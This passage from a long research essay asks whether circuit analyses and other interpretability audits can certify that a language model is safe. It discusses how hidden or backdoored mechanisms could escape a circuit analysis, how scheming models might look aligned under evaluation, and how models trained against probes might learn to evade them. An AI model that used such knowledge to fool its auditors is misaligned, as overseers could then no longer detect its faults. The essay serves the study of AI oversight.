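This is the strongest case for the argument that circuits inherit the fragility of attribution, because two models that compute different things receive the same explanation. The possibility is more than theoretical, since Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso show that the part of a model outside a published circuit can decide the answer on ordinary prompts. They do not show that a dangerous mechanism has gone undetected in a circuit analysis this way. An auditor can look for problems outside the circuit by searching for the prompts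 with the highest error, which requires keeping the individual errors as well as the average.

### Many circuits in one small network

Even with an adequate set of prompts, an analyst may find several circuits that fit one model equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* studied networks small enough for the researchers to list every possible circuit. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that gave only correct answers.

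They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. The interpretation can depend on which activations are counted as "true". For example, suppose a neuron has an activation of 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when only one is true, and 1 when both are true. With a threshold of 0.25, the neuron computes "or", but with a threshold of 0.75, it computes "and". The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

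The researchers also worked in the other direction, writing down two algorithms for exclusive-or and searching for places in the network that could implement them. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. So finding a mapping that passed every interchange test for one algorithm did not rule out the other.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute more gates at once reduced the count, but only up to about four gates. This is consistent with spare capacity being part of the cause, although the counts also depend on how many combinations there are to try.

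These figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection can count as two, though few people would call them rival explanations. The circuit test is also lenient, because it checks only whether the selected part works alone, not what the deleted part was doing. The paper suggests that analysts should have to give a causal justification for leaving components out. In the similar network from the "Which Circuit is it?" series, patching the part outside each circuit left a single set of neurons with the top score.

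The networks are also tiny. The researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers had only three neurons each. They accept that the problem might disappear in large language models, but say that anyone who believes it does should show why.

### When the analyst changes the settings

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their general logic. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would submit compatible documentation for the same real language model if they used the same tool with different but defensible settings.

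The model was GPT-2 small and the task was again the one about Mary and John. Mahale varied seven choices drawn from published software, including how to score edges, what to replace excluded activations with, how to measure success and how strict a threshold to use. Crossing the options gave 18,480 combinations, but one scoring method crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and in the rest no circuit met the threshold. A fixed rule then converted each circuit into a short statement about which layers contribute most (early, middle or late) and how large the circuit is.

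The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement (41.1%) described a large circuit mainly in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) described a small circuit mainly in the late layers. Even when everyone had to use the same measure of success, the most influential of the seven choices, the statements still differed in 59.4% of pairs.

Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size, as Mahale points out. About a third of the circuits had only 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000, out of 32,491 in the whole model. A description of 10 edges can be expected to differ from a description of 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, 27.1% of pairs disagreed. Among random sets of edges of the same sizes, 38.2% of pairs disagreed, so the discovered circuits contain some information about the model.

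Neither percentage is a good guide to what an individual analyst should expect. With the full statement, every circuit of 5,000 edges or more gave the same answer, but random sets of that size did too, because thousands of edges touch nearly every component. Among circuits of 2,000 edges or fewer, disagreement at a given size ranged from 34% to 58%. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, random sets were more consistent than the discovered circuits, so a consistent report can be uninformative.

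Mahale's results cover one model and one task, and a planned replication on a second model had not been run when the paper appeared. The results still undermine the idea that a circuit analysis with reasonable settings can stand alone as evidence.

### When only the inputs change

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* appears to reach the opposite conclusion about what different circuits mean. Bayat Makou and colleagues gave five Pythia models a copying task. A simplified prompt is "A B C D … A B C", where the letters stand for unrelated words and the model has to answer "D". The researchers varied only how common the words were in the models' training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control, and ran the ACDC search three times for each, producing 15 circuits per model and 75 in total.

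The circuits for rare and common words looked different. A standard measure of overlap divides the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in either. In Pythia-1.4b, the average overlap was 0.385 between circuits for the same frequency band and 0.366 between circuits for different bands. Circuits for rare words were also larger in the four bigger models. A researcher who compared only the diagrams might conclude that the models handle rare and common words with different mechanisms.

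To test this, the researchers started with the edges shared by the circuits for all five conditions, then added the edges found for only one condition and measured how much accuracy improved. In Pythia-1.4b, the extra edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on the words they were found with and by 0.733 on the other words. Edges specialised for one band should have helped far less on the other words. In the four larger models, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the edges shared by all five and a full circuit.

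The original band still had a small advantage, of 0.016 to 0.029 across the five models. This advantage disappeared when the researchers set excluded activations to zero instead of taking them from another prompt, and they infer that the original test produced it. The evidence for this is weak, because zeroing left the three largest models with almost no accuracy, so any difference would have been hard to detect.

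Their control experiment is more convincing. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The same circuit analysis found an overlap of only 0.211 between rules, against 0.789 within a rule, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms when they exist, at least in small models where the mechanisms use clearly separate components.

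Bayat Makou and colleagues also copied internal states between prompts from different bands, and the models gave the source prompt's answer as reliably as when both prompts came from the same band. They interpret this as causal evidence that the representations are interchangeable. But they copied the whole state at the final position, and in most of the models the best layer was at or near the end of the network. A state that close to the output already largely contains the answer, so this test gives little evidence about how the model arrived at it.

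### Why the two studies disagree

Mahale measured whether pairs of circuits succeed on the same prompts, found almost no relationship beyond chance, and concluded that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about their own circuits. The table shows how different the experiments were.

| | Mahale | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
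| Models | GPT-2 small | five Pythia models |
| What changed between circuits | the analyst's settings | the words in the prompts |
| How edges were chosen | gradient-based scores | ACDC, which patches edges |
| Accuracy of the circuits | 51% to 95%, rising with size | at least 80% of the model's own accuracy in the four larger models |
| Test of similar function | whether two circuits succeed on the same prompts | whether edges found on some words help with others |

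The choice of edges probably explains a good deal of this. Gradient methods score each edge separately and keep the highest-ranked ones, which may not connect into a working path. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used one such method to find circuits of the same sizes as ACDC's, the circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the larger models' accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC's. Many of Mahale's circuits also barely work, since 51% is about what guessing would achieve in a task with two candidate names. Two circuits that both fail at a task are poor evidence that the model has two mechanisms for it.

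The measures of similarity differ too. Mahale used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two circuits are each right on a share *a* of prompts and make unrelated mistakes, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share *a*² + (1 − *a*)² of prompts. Mahale observed 60.3% agreement, but the kappa was only 0.015 because nearly all of that agreement could be due to chance.

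Kappa is a demanding measure when circuits are usually correct, because it then depends on whether they make the same few mistakes. In the four larger Pythia models, the circuits' average accuracy was between 88% and 96%. If their mistakes were unrelated, two circuits would agree 79% of the time at 88% accuracy and 92% of the time at 96%. Bayat Makou and colleagues observed agreement of 78% to 93%, so their supposedly interchangeable circuits could also have a kappa close to zero. The raw findings are compatible, and the papers differ mainly in what they mean by "interchangeable".

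The circuits share a large set of edges, which is better evidence for a single mechanism than good performance on new words, since any general method of copying would work on all words. The shared set includes most of the attention heads that earlier research associates with copying. Some of these heads look at the previous word, and others use that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. A low kappa doesn't prove that two circuits represent different mechanisms, because circuits that keep different redundant edges can fail on different prompts.

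In the copying task, each model most likely has one main mechanism with many redundant connections, and ACDC keeps a different selection of them each time. Even circuits for the same frequency band shared only 21% to 27% of their edges across all three searches in Pythia-1.4b, yet they worked equally well on one another's test prompts. Mahale's study provides no comparable evidence of a common mechanism behind the statements, but its circuits are weaker, so they are little evidence of several mechanisms either.

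### Freedom for the analyst and room for a different model

Each of these comparisons used a single model. The 85 perfect circuits all come from one set of weights, as do the 7,561 in Mahale's study. The results therefore show how much freedom an analyst has in choosing a circuit, but not that a dangerous model and a safe one would get the same report.

Analytic freedom can still be a safety problem if the analyst has an interest in the result. A company that can choose among thousands of defensible circuit analyses might only have to run several and publish the most reassuring one, without altering the model or reporting anything false. Mahale proposes that providers declare the full range of acceptable settings in advance and report how many support the claim. The most common claim about GPT-2 small had the support of 41.1% of the analyses, while even Mahale's loosest standard requires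 80%.

In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack and colleagues (2024) altered image classifiers so that their visual circuits changed while their accuracy held. This resembles the manipulation of heat maps, but it is weaker evidence about circuits in general. They found the circuits with gradient-based scores, so the result may reflect the fragility of that attribution method. They also had less success manipulating several circuits at once, which suggests that examining more circuits helps guard against manipulation. And the altered classifiers may compute their answers differently, in which case the changed circuits correctly describe a changed mechanism.

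The argument that different mechanisms can produce the same report therefore rests mainly on the remainder. It is strong in principle, because any fixed threshold and set of prompts will leave room for components that the circuit omits. None of these experiments measured how often training produces a harmful component that the circuit would omit.

### The dead-salmon argument

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that attribution and mechanistic methods share a deeper statistical weakness. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures, because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. For example, if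 each of 10,000 locations has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false positive, an analysis will find about ten "active" locations in pure noise.

Méloux and colleagues passed 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of the language model BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this with better than trivial accuracy. They cite other studies in which saliency maps, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction also produced plausible explanations of random networks. If all of these methods can produce plausible explanations of a network that has learned nothing, plausibility alone is poor evidence that an explanation of a trained network is correct.

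They trace the problem to non-identifiability. In statistics, a model with parameters θ is identifiable if different parameters always lead to different distributions of data:

θ ≠ θ′ implies *P*_θ ≠ *P*_θ′

Without this property, even unlimited data can't determine which parameters are correct. In interpretability, the explanation corresponds to θ, and the data are the network's inputs, activations and outputs. Predictive methods such as probes have this problem because many predictors fit the same data. Causal methods have it because a network may contain several pathways that can each produce the behaviour on their own, like Yavuz's separate groups of neurons. In both cases, the analyst's choice of dataset or algorithm determines which of the possible explanations they get, and that explanation may fail on new inputs.

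This accounts well for Mahale's results and for the many circuits found in small networks, and it also explains why moving from heat maps to interventions could not solve everything. The small-network results are not independent support, though, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares three of its four authors with *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Méloux and colleagues also admit that identifiability is so far only an analogy here, because nobody has yet stated interpretability questions as formal statistical problems.

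Also, an auditor needs a reliable answer to their question more than a unique explanation. For example, an auditor checking a lending model for gender bias could find several valid circuits that differ in which attention heads carry the applicant's income, while tests of each circuit and the rest of the model all rule out any influence of gender.

A plausible explanation of a random network can be true. Random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so a probe may correctly detect information about sentiment in the activations. But it would be a mistake to infer from this that the network learned to represent sentiment.

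Méloux and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and accepting a finding only if the trained network gives a clearly different result. For probes, this check eliminated some false discoveries and made others look much less impressive. The copying circuits passed a related test that used random edges instead of random weights. Each circuit outperformed 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and removing it reduced accuracy to zero or almost zero.

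Méloux and colleagues call the random network "a very low bar". It is also the wrong comparison for an audit, because an auditor already knows that the model has learned something and wants to rule out a particular hidden mechanism. Méloux and colleagues propose more broadly that findings be tested against meaningful alternatives. An auditor could do this by planting such a mechanism in a copy of the model and running the same circuit analysis with the same prompts and settings. If the report doesn't change, the original report was not evidence that the mechanism was absent.

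## Whether more capable models have more room to pass a fixed inspection

A circuit analysis that catches a planted mechanism in a small model might miss the same mechanism in a much larger one. A simple counting argument suggests that every fixed inspection loses force in this way:

1. An inspection with a fixed format returns at most *k* numbers.
2. A model has *p* parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and developers keep building models with more of them.
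3. If *p* grows while *k* stays the same, more and more models are compatible with any given report.
4. Some of these models compute something unwanted.
5. A reassuring report is therefore weaker evidence about a larger model.

The argument applies to both heat maps and circuits because it depends only on the size of the report. Premise 3 follows from standard mathematics under mild assumptions, but the conclusion requires much more.

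### Counting the free dimensions

Treat a model as a point in a space with *p* dimensions, and suppose that the report changes smoothly as the parameters change. A small change *u* to the parameters then changes the report by about *Ju*, where *J* is a table of derivatives with *k* rows and *p* columns. The report stays the same, to first order, if

*Ju* = 0

Matching the report puts *k* conditions on the model's *p* parameters, so the solutions form a space of at least *p* − *k* dimensions. If none of the conditions is redundant, then by the implicit function theorem, the models near the original with exactly the same report form a surface of *p* − *k* dimensions. For example, if the report gives the sum of a model's parameters, the compatible models form a line when there are two parameters and a plane when there are three.

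GPT-2 small has 124.5 million parameters, according to *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025), and the graph that Mahale used for it has 32,491 edges. An inspection that gives every edge a score therefore leaves

124,500,000 − 32,491 = 124,467,509

dimensions free, or 99.97% of them. A circuit diagram constrains the model even less, because it only records whether each edge is in or out. Most tiny changes to the parameters don't push any edge across the threshold, so the compatible models usually fill a region with all *p* dimensions.

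In practice *k* tends to grow with the model. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts each edge separately at every position in the prompt. On the task about Mary and John, this gives about 0.59 million edges for GPT-2 small and 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B. The larger model has 43 times as many edges and about 64 times as many parameters, and *p* − *k* still rises from about 124 million to nearly 8 billion.

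### Counting functions instead

Many of the free dimensions make no difference to what the model does. Take a network with two parameters that computes *w*₂ · max(0, *w*₁*x*), where *w*₁ is positive, and suppose the report gives the output at *x* = 1, which is *w*₁*w*₂. If that output is 6, the parameters could be (1, 6), (2, 3), (3, 2) or any other positive pair whose product is 6, so one dimension is free. But all these networks return 6*x* for positive inputs and 0 for the rest, so the report determines the function completely.

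Transformers have similar redundancy. An attention head scores each pair of positions by multiplying a list of numbers called a query by another called a key. If the queries are transformed with an invertible matrix and the keys are adjusted to compensate, every score stays the same. These lists have 64 entries in GPT-2 small, which gives 64² = 4,096 free dimensions per head. The matrices that carry information out of the head allow another 4,096. Across 144 heads, that makes 1,179,648 dimensions in which the function does not change, 36 times as many as the edge scores constrain. But they are less than 1% of *p*, so most of the count remains after subtracting them. Other changes may affect the outputs too little to matter, and it is unclear how many dimensions those account for.

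A weaker version of premise 3 holds for functions. A larger network can usually do whatever a smaller one does, by leaving its extra units at zero. If the inspection ignores inactive units, every function that could pass at the smaller size can still pass at the larger one, and others may join them. (The number of valid circuits also grew with network size in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, but those were rival explanations of one model, not rival models.)

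But this growth starts from a number that is already unmanageable, since infinitely many functions fit the attribution for the thermometer model, which has only two inputs. Still, a report that leaves nearly everything open can rule out one particular fault in a model of any size. If changing only the applicant's gender never changes a lending model's score, the model makes no direct use of gender. Size matters more for how much work it takes to establish this.

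### Which compatible model does training produce?

Premise 4 establishes only that bad compatible models exist. What an auditor needs is

P(bad | report) = (probability that training gives a bad compatible model) / (probability that it gives any compatible model)

Suppose a million models are compatible with a report and all but one are bad. If training produces the good one in 99.9% of the cases where it produces any of the million, the risk that a model compatible with the report is bad is still only 0.1%.

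People disagree about whether training favours well-behaved models. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks, and a former employee described doubts about its plans in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. In the discussion beneath it, one commenter compares training to Bayesian selection, which starts by favouring some models and then updates on data. Someone replied that training may favour simple models, but that this "doesn't necessarily get rid of scheming". Neither side offers a measurement, but the objection seems right, because "behave well when someone is checking" may be as simple a rule as "behave well".

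The step from size to capability also needs more support, since better data or longer training can make a model more capable without changing *p*. To pass an inspection deliberately, a model needs the capacity for a mechanism that the report omits, knowledge of what the inspection examines, and a motive to satisfy it.

Liu and Chen's planted pathways show that small models already have the capacity to pass a fixed inspection. But Liu and Chen added these pathways by editing the models from outside, so this is not evidence that a model could rearrange its own activations in the same way.

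A model's knowledge of how it is inspected probably grows with its capability. Christiano (2026) writes in *Returning to ARC* that AI systems are "already fully aware that they are being evaluated". This is most plausible for tests of behaviour, where the prompt can reveal the test. An auditor who records activations on ordinary prompts gives the model no comparable clue. However, a model may have learned about standard interpretability methods from its training data, and it could prepare for them without knowing when anyone will use them.

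A model's parameter count does not show what motive it has. Christiano, who now runs ARC, describes two possibilities. A model might seek reward and try to avoid penalties, or it might have a long-term goal and want developers to deploy it as widely as possible. In the second case, it would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation. He says it is not clear that scaling up current training would make models robustly seek reward.

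A harmful mechanism can also escape an inspection by accident, which requires capacity alone. Selection pressure doesn't require knowledge or a motive either.

### Inspections that grow with the model

The argument depends largely on the inspection staying fixed, since auditors can enlarge their inspections too. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the computation required for CircuitLasso, a method that searches for circuits of individual neurons. The computation grows in proportion to *L*(*L* − 1)*d*², where *L* is the number of places searched in the network and *d* is the number of neurons at each. If a transformer doubles in both depth and width, its parameters increase about eightfold and the computation for the search about sixteenfold. That increase is large but manageable, though the search finds a circuit for a chosen task and does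 not test every combination of components.

ARC would let the explanation grow as fast as the model. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano describes a family of estimators

*G*ₘ(*X* | π)

where *X* is some quantity to predict about the network, π is the explanation, and *m* is the amount of computation available. For a structured network with a trillion parameters, he hopes for one explanation of roughly a trillion parameters that would help answer typical questions about it. That would make *k* about as large as *p*, and the counting argument would no longer apply.

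Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* says that such an explanation may be as incomprehensible as the network itself, and proposes that an algorithm read it instead of a person. Christiano also says that answering a very specific question, one that takes *n* bits to state, may need another *n* bits of advice. This could be a problem for an auditor who wants to know how a model responds to a particular trigger. The auditor could still ask for the overall probability of a harmful output without knowing the trigger.

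Capable models could do some of the work. Christiano writes that language models can increasingly automate ARC's research, and ARC is hiring someone to lead that effort. But he also thinks AI research on conceptual questions may remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance, and he worries that people may be unable to tell whether an AI assistant has found a real threat or is raising a false alarm. An untrustworthy assistant would weaken the inspection even if it could produce many reports.

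### Olah's conjecture

The counting argument suggests that inspection gets steadily less informative as models grow. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, reports a less gloomy expectation. Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, drew a curve that falls, rises and falls again:

- Simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to understand.
- Somewhat stronger models are harder, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused ones.
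- Stronger models still have crisper concepts. Olah's example was that the image classifier InceptionV1 is more interpretable than the older AlexNet.
- Around human-level performance, the concepts stay crisp but start to become alien to people.

Hubinger thought the final drop might come from relying on unaided human overseers, and that an overseer with AI assistance might avoid it. Olah commented that the post was "a pretty accurate description" of his views.

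Extra capacity helps the auditor on the rising part of the curve. This is consistent with the count, because *p* − *k* measures how many models fit a report, while Olah was concerned with how well people can understand the concepts in one model.

The evidence in 2019 was thin. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post later, objected that image classifiers only appear to use human-like concepts, since researchers didn't know how the networks construct them. He added that a concept may be easy to understand but hard to find. For example, neuroscientists struggle to recover familiar human concepts from the wiring of a brain. Filan also knew of no new insight into Go from examining the internals of Go programs, although people had learned a lot from watching the programs play. When someone asked Olah about AlphaGo Zero, which played better than humans, he said he could offer only "wild speculation".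 He guessed that it had abstractions human players lacked, and hoped that people could understand them with effort.

More recent evidence addresses the narrower question of how circuit size changes with model size. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains a model further to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections. On the task about Mary and John, this reduced the circuit in GPT-2 small from 256 edges to 58 at the same accuracy. The method gave circuits of similar size in Qwen3-4B, which has 22 times as many candidate edges. The median circuit had between 150 and 170 edges in each model, or 7.5% of the graph in GPT-2 small and 0.37% in Qwen3-4B.

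This is some evidence that a circuit for a simple behaviour need not grow with the model. However, the number of edges outside the median circuit grew from about 1,900 to about 45,000, and an auditor would worry about a hidden mechanism there. These circuits also describe models altered by the extra training. The result does not test Olah's curve, because a small circuit may still contain alien concepts.

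Nobody appears to have traced that curve through a series of language models up to the frontier. Tanyel and Ayvaz's patching experiments included unusually large models for this kind of work, but stopped at 32 billion parameters. A proper test would have researchers spend the same effort on the same tasks for each model, then measure how well their explanations predicted the results of new interventions. Without such a test, claims that stronger models become clearer or more opaque are guesses.

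### The cost of finding a circuit

Theory gives a better reason than the parameter count to worry about size. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked how the work of finding a circuit grows with the network. They studied multilayer perceptrons and treated each neuron as a separate component. One of their problems is, given a network *M*, an input *x* and a limit *u*, to find a circuit *C* of at most *u* neurons with

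*C*(*x*) = *M*(*x*)

An analyst can check a proposed circuit by running it once, but finding one is NP-hard. Every known method takes time that grows faster than any polynomial in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe no polynomial-time method exists. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and Adolfi and colleagues also rule out efficient methods that guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

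If the circuit has to match the model on every input, even checking a proposed circuit is hard. A model with 300 yes-or-no input features has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible inputs. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, this global version belongs to a harder class of problems than the local one. They think this gap partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset can fail elsewhere.

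Some useful questions remain easy to answer. An analyst can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, which takes at most as many steps as there are neurons. The circuit just before the change works on that input, and the last neuron removed is essential to it. However, the circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons and may not work on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that searches like ACDC succeed because they solve easier problems of this kind. Exhaustive tests of a small group are also feasible in a large network, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the size of the group, not the size of the network. Testing every subset of Yavuz's 12 neurons would take no more runs in a model a thousand times larger.

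These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. An auditor rarely needs the smallest circuit, so the difficulty of finding it is not by itself a barrier to safety. The difficulty of checking every input is a more serious problem. Cryptographic results add to this concern, because they show that under standard assumptions someone can plant behaviour that no efficient test will detect, at least in certain models.

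### Does surprising behaviour always have a reason?

Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* conjectures that surprising properties of a model, such as never doing something harmful on any of an enormous number of inputs, have explanations that a computer can check efficiently. The name comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason.

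The formal version concerns reversible logic circuits, which turn each string of 3*n* bits into a different string of the same length. Let *P* be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs with that ending. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of violating *P*, so the probability that none does would be about

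(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For *n* = 10, the expected number of violations is about a thousand, and the probability of none is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit with property *P* therefore almost certainly has some structure that prevents violations. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has the property for an obvious reason.

ARC conjectures that an efficient checker exists that takes a circuit and a short explanation, and accepts some explanation for every circuit with property *P* but none for 99% of random circuits. ARC notes that changing 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. The weaker version allows the checker to accept some circuits that lack the property.

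If the conjecture is true, and something similar holds for trained networks, then a model that is safe on every input has a reason for being safe that is not hopelessly long. This would be encouraging, although an accepted explanation would be strong evidence of safety rather than proof. An auditor would have to be especially careful with a model that someone had designed to be one of the exceptions. The conjecture also doesn't provide a way to find the explanation. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) brings the conjecture closer to machine learning by proposing wide neural networks with random weights in place of random logic circuits. It proves that the outputs of such networks are nearly independent when the activation function is non-linear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. But a network with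 random weights has learned nothing, so this result is still far from applying to frontier models.

Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon by training. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He uses GPT-5.6 to illustrate the current state of the art. Anyone can measure how often it solves simple mathematics problems by running it, but nobody can predict that rate by analyzing its mechanism.

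### How much of a model must an auditor explain?

Proving that a model has no deceptive mechanism seems to require explaining nearly everything in it. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, asks whether explaining 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough. Any fixed percentage becomes less reassuring as models grow, because the unexplained part grows too. An unexplained 0.1% is 124,500 parameters in GPT-2 small, but in a trillion-parameter model it is a billion, eight times as many as GPT-2 small has in total.

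A commenter on the post suggests a way around this. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and wouldn't have to prove that the rest was harmless. The suggestion is good because it separates using an explanation to certify a model from using it to replace the model. An explanation that covers everything except a backdoor is worthless for certifying the original model, but running the explanation in the model's place would avoid that backdoor.

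The replacement has to be good enough that people would use it. Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah, gave a suitable standard in the 2019 discussion: an interpretable network should be able to replace the original with no effect on final accuracy. Current explanations fall far short of this standard. According to a reply to the 99.9% proposal, the best ones account for an estimated 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of a model that they try to explain. The replacement model in *Circuit Tracing* also falls well short.

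Another objection in the replies is that a reconstruction can contain computation that nobody has understood. For example, a feature labelled "sports" might have the value 0.731 on one input and 0.732 on another. A researcher would read both values as "this is about sports", but later parts of the network could use the last digit as a signal. Rounding the values and checking whether the replacement still works would detect this case. A harder problem, described in the same reply, is that many rules that each make sense may have unexpected effects in combination.

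A more optimistic commenter argues that auditors don't need a complete account. On this view, a capable, nearly aligned model will either help its developers align its successors or pretend to be aligned while preserving its own goals. An auditor would only have to find out whether deception was high and rising or low and falling. That question is much easier if these are the only two stable outcomes and the measure of deception is reliable. The commenter concedes that the problem could become truly hard if the argument's assumptions fail.

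Percentages may be the wrong measure in any case. Write a model's score for a harmful action on input *x* as

*s*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) + *r*(*x*)

where *c* is the contribution of the explained part and *r* is everything else, and suppose the model acts when *s* is above zero. If *c* is never above −5 and *r* is never above 2, the model never takes the action, even if *r* involves 90% of the parameters. If *r* can reach 10, it could cause the action even if it involves only 0.1% of them. An auditor therefore needs an upper limit on what the unexplained part can do, and the limit has to hold for every input the model might receive. Nobody appears to have established a useful limit of this kind for a frontier language model.

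## What happens when the inspection is used in training

The same inspection tool can be reliable in an audit but unreliable as a training signal. Researchers measure its error rate on models that were trained without it. Once training uses the tool, the optimiser adjusts the model to get better results from it, and the measured error rate no longer applies.

Suppose one training run in ten produces a bad model, and a tool flags 90% of the bad models and none of the good ones. If developers inspect each finished model and discard the flagged ones, 1 in 91 of the remaining models is bad, or about 1.1%. Suppose they instead keep training each flagged model against the tool until it passes. Some of these models pass because they have become good, while a share *q* pass and are still bad. The overall share of bad models is then

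0.01 + 0.09*q*

If *q* is 0, this is 1%, so training on the tool works slightly better than the audit, and the developers don't have to discard anything. If *q* is 0.5, it is 5.5%. If *q* is 1, it is 10%, the same as with no tool, even though every model has a reassuring report.

The tool's 90% success rate in audits does not determine *q*. Many different models would get a good report, and *q* depends on whether training more easily finds one that behaves well or one that only gets a good report. An audit involves no such search, because the auditor inspects a fixed model.

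Discarding flagged models and starting again does not cause this problem by itself. If each new run is independent of the last, about 1.1% of the models that pass are bad, however often the developers restart. But developers usually change the data or the rewards after a failed audit. If they keep whichever changes lead to a pass, the audit gradually becomes a training signal.

### Early proposals to train with interpretability tools

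Hubinger proposed putting such tools into training well before anyone had suitable ones. His post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) addresses a limitation of ordinary adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and developers train the model on them. A model might misbehave only when it sees the prime factors of a certain enormous number, and the adversary can't write that input because nobody can factor the number. In the relaxed version, the adversary only has to describe the input. An overseer then estimates how likely the model is to misbehave on inputs that fit the description, and training penalises the model accordingly, with more weight on inputs likely to occur in deployment.

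The overseer can't test the model on an input that nobody can write, so they need a tool that reveals from the model's internals what it would do. The tool must also stay accurate when the model is trained against it.

Several proposals in Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) use relaxed adversarial training, which makes the overseer's judgement part of the training objective. Another, "intermittent oversight", has an overseer inspect the model at intervals during training. This is closer to a series of audits, so the inspection tool doesn't have to withstand direct optimisation, but it must detect deception before the model is capable enough to hide it.

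### Reward or gradient

Experiments on training with internal signals have mostly used probes, which are far simpler than the tools Hubinger had in mind. A probe gives a score to each text that a model writes, based on the model's activations. Write π(τ) for the probability that the model writes text τ, and *c*(τ) for the probe's score, where a high score means the probe detects something unwanted. Training tries to lower the average score, Σ π(τ)*c*(τ). By the product rule, a small change to the model changes this average by

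Σ *c*(τ) · (change in π(τ)) + Σ π(τ) · (change in *c*(τ))

The first sum falls when the model writes fewer texts with high scores. The second falls when the same texts get lower scores, which requires only a change in the activations. If developers use the score only as a reward, training uses only the first sum. If they let gradients pass through the probe into the model, training uses both. They can also compute the score on a frozen copy of the original model, so that *c*(τ) can't change.

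Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used a frozen copy to reduce false factual claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT. Probes flagged claims that were probably false, and the model then chose whether to maintain, retract or correct each one. Other probes, reading the frozen copy's activations, rewarded good retractions and corrections. The researchers, who work at Goodfire, report 58% fewer false claims, but this describes the whole system, which picks the best of 32 attempted corrections and inserts it into the answer:

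- 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 came from the inserted corrections, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 came from fixing or retracting the flagged claims themselves.

An untrained model with the same monitoring and inserted corrections achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so about half of the headline result did not depend on the training. The 10-point improvement seems real, because the trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6). However, Gemini 2.5 Pro both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the results, so a consistent error could affect both. The researchers checked some of its labels by hand.

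Applying the reward probes to the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's made essentially no difference to how many false claims the system resolved, though this comparison used a single training run. Prasad and colleagues infer that learning the intended behaviour was easier here than evading the probe, and say this might change with further optimisation.

### Does the original probe still work?

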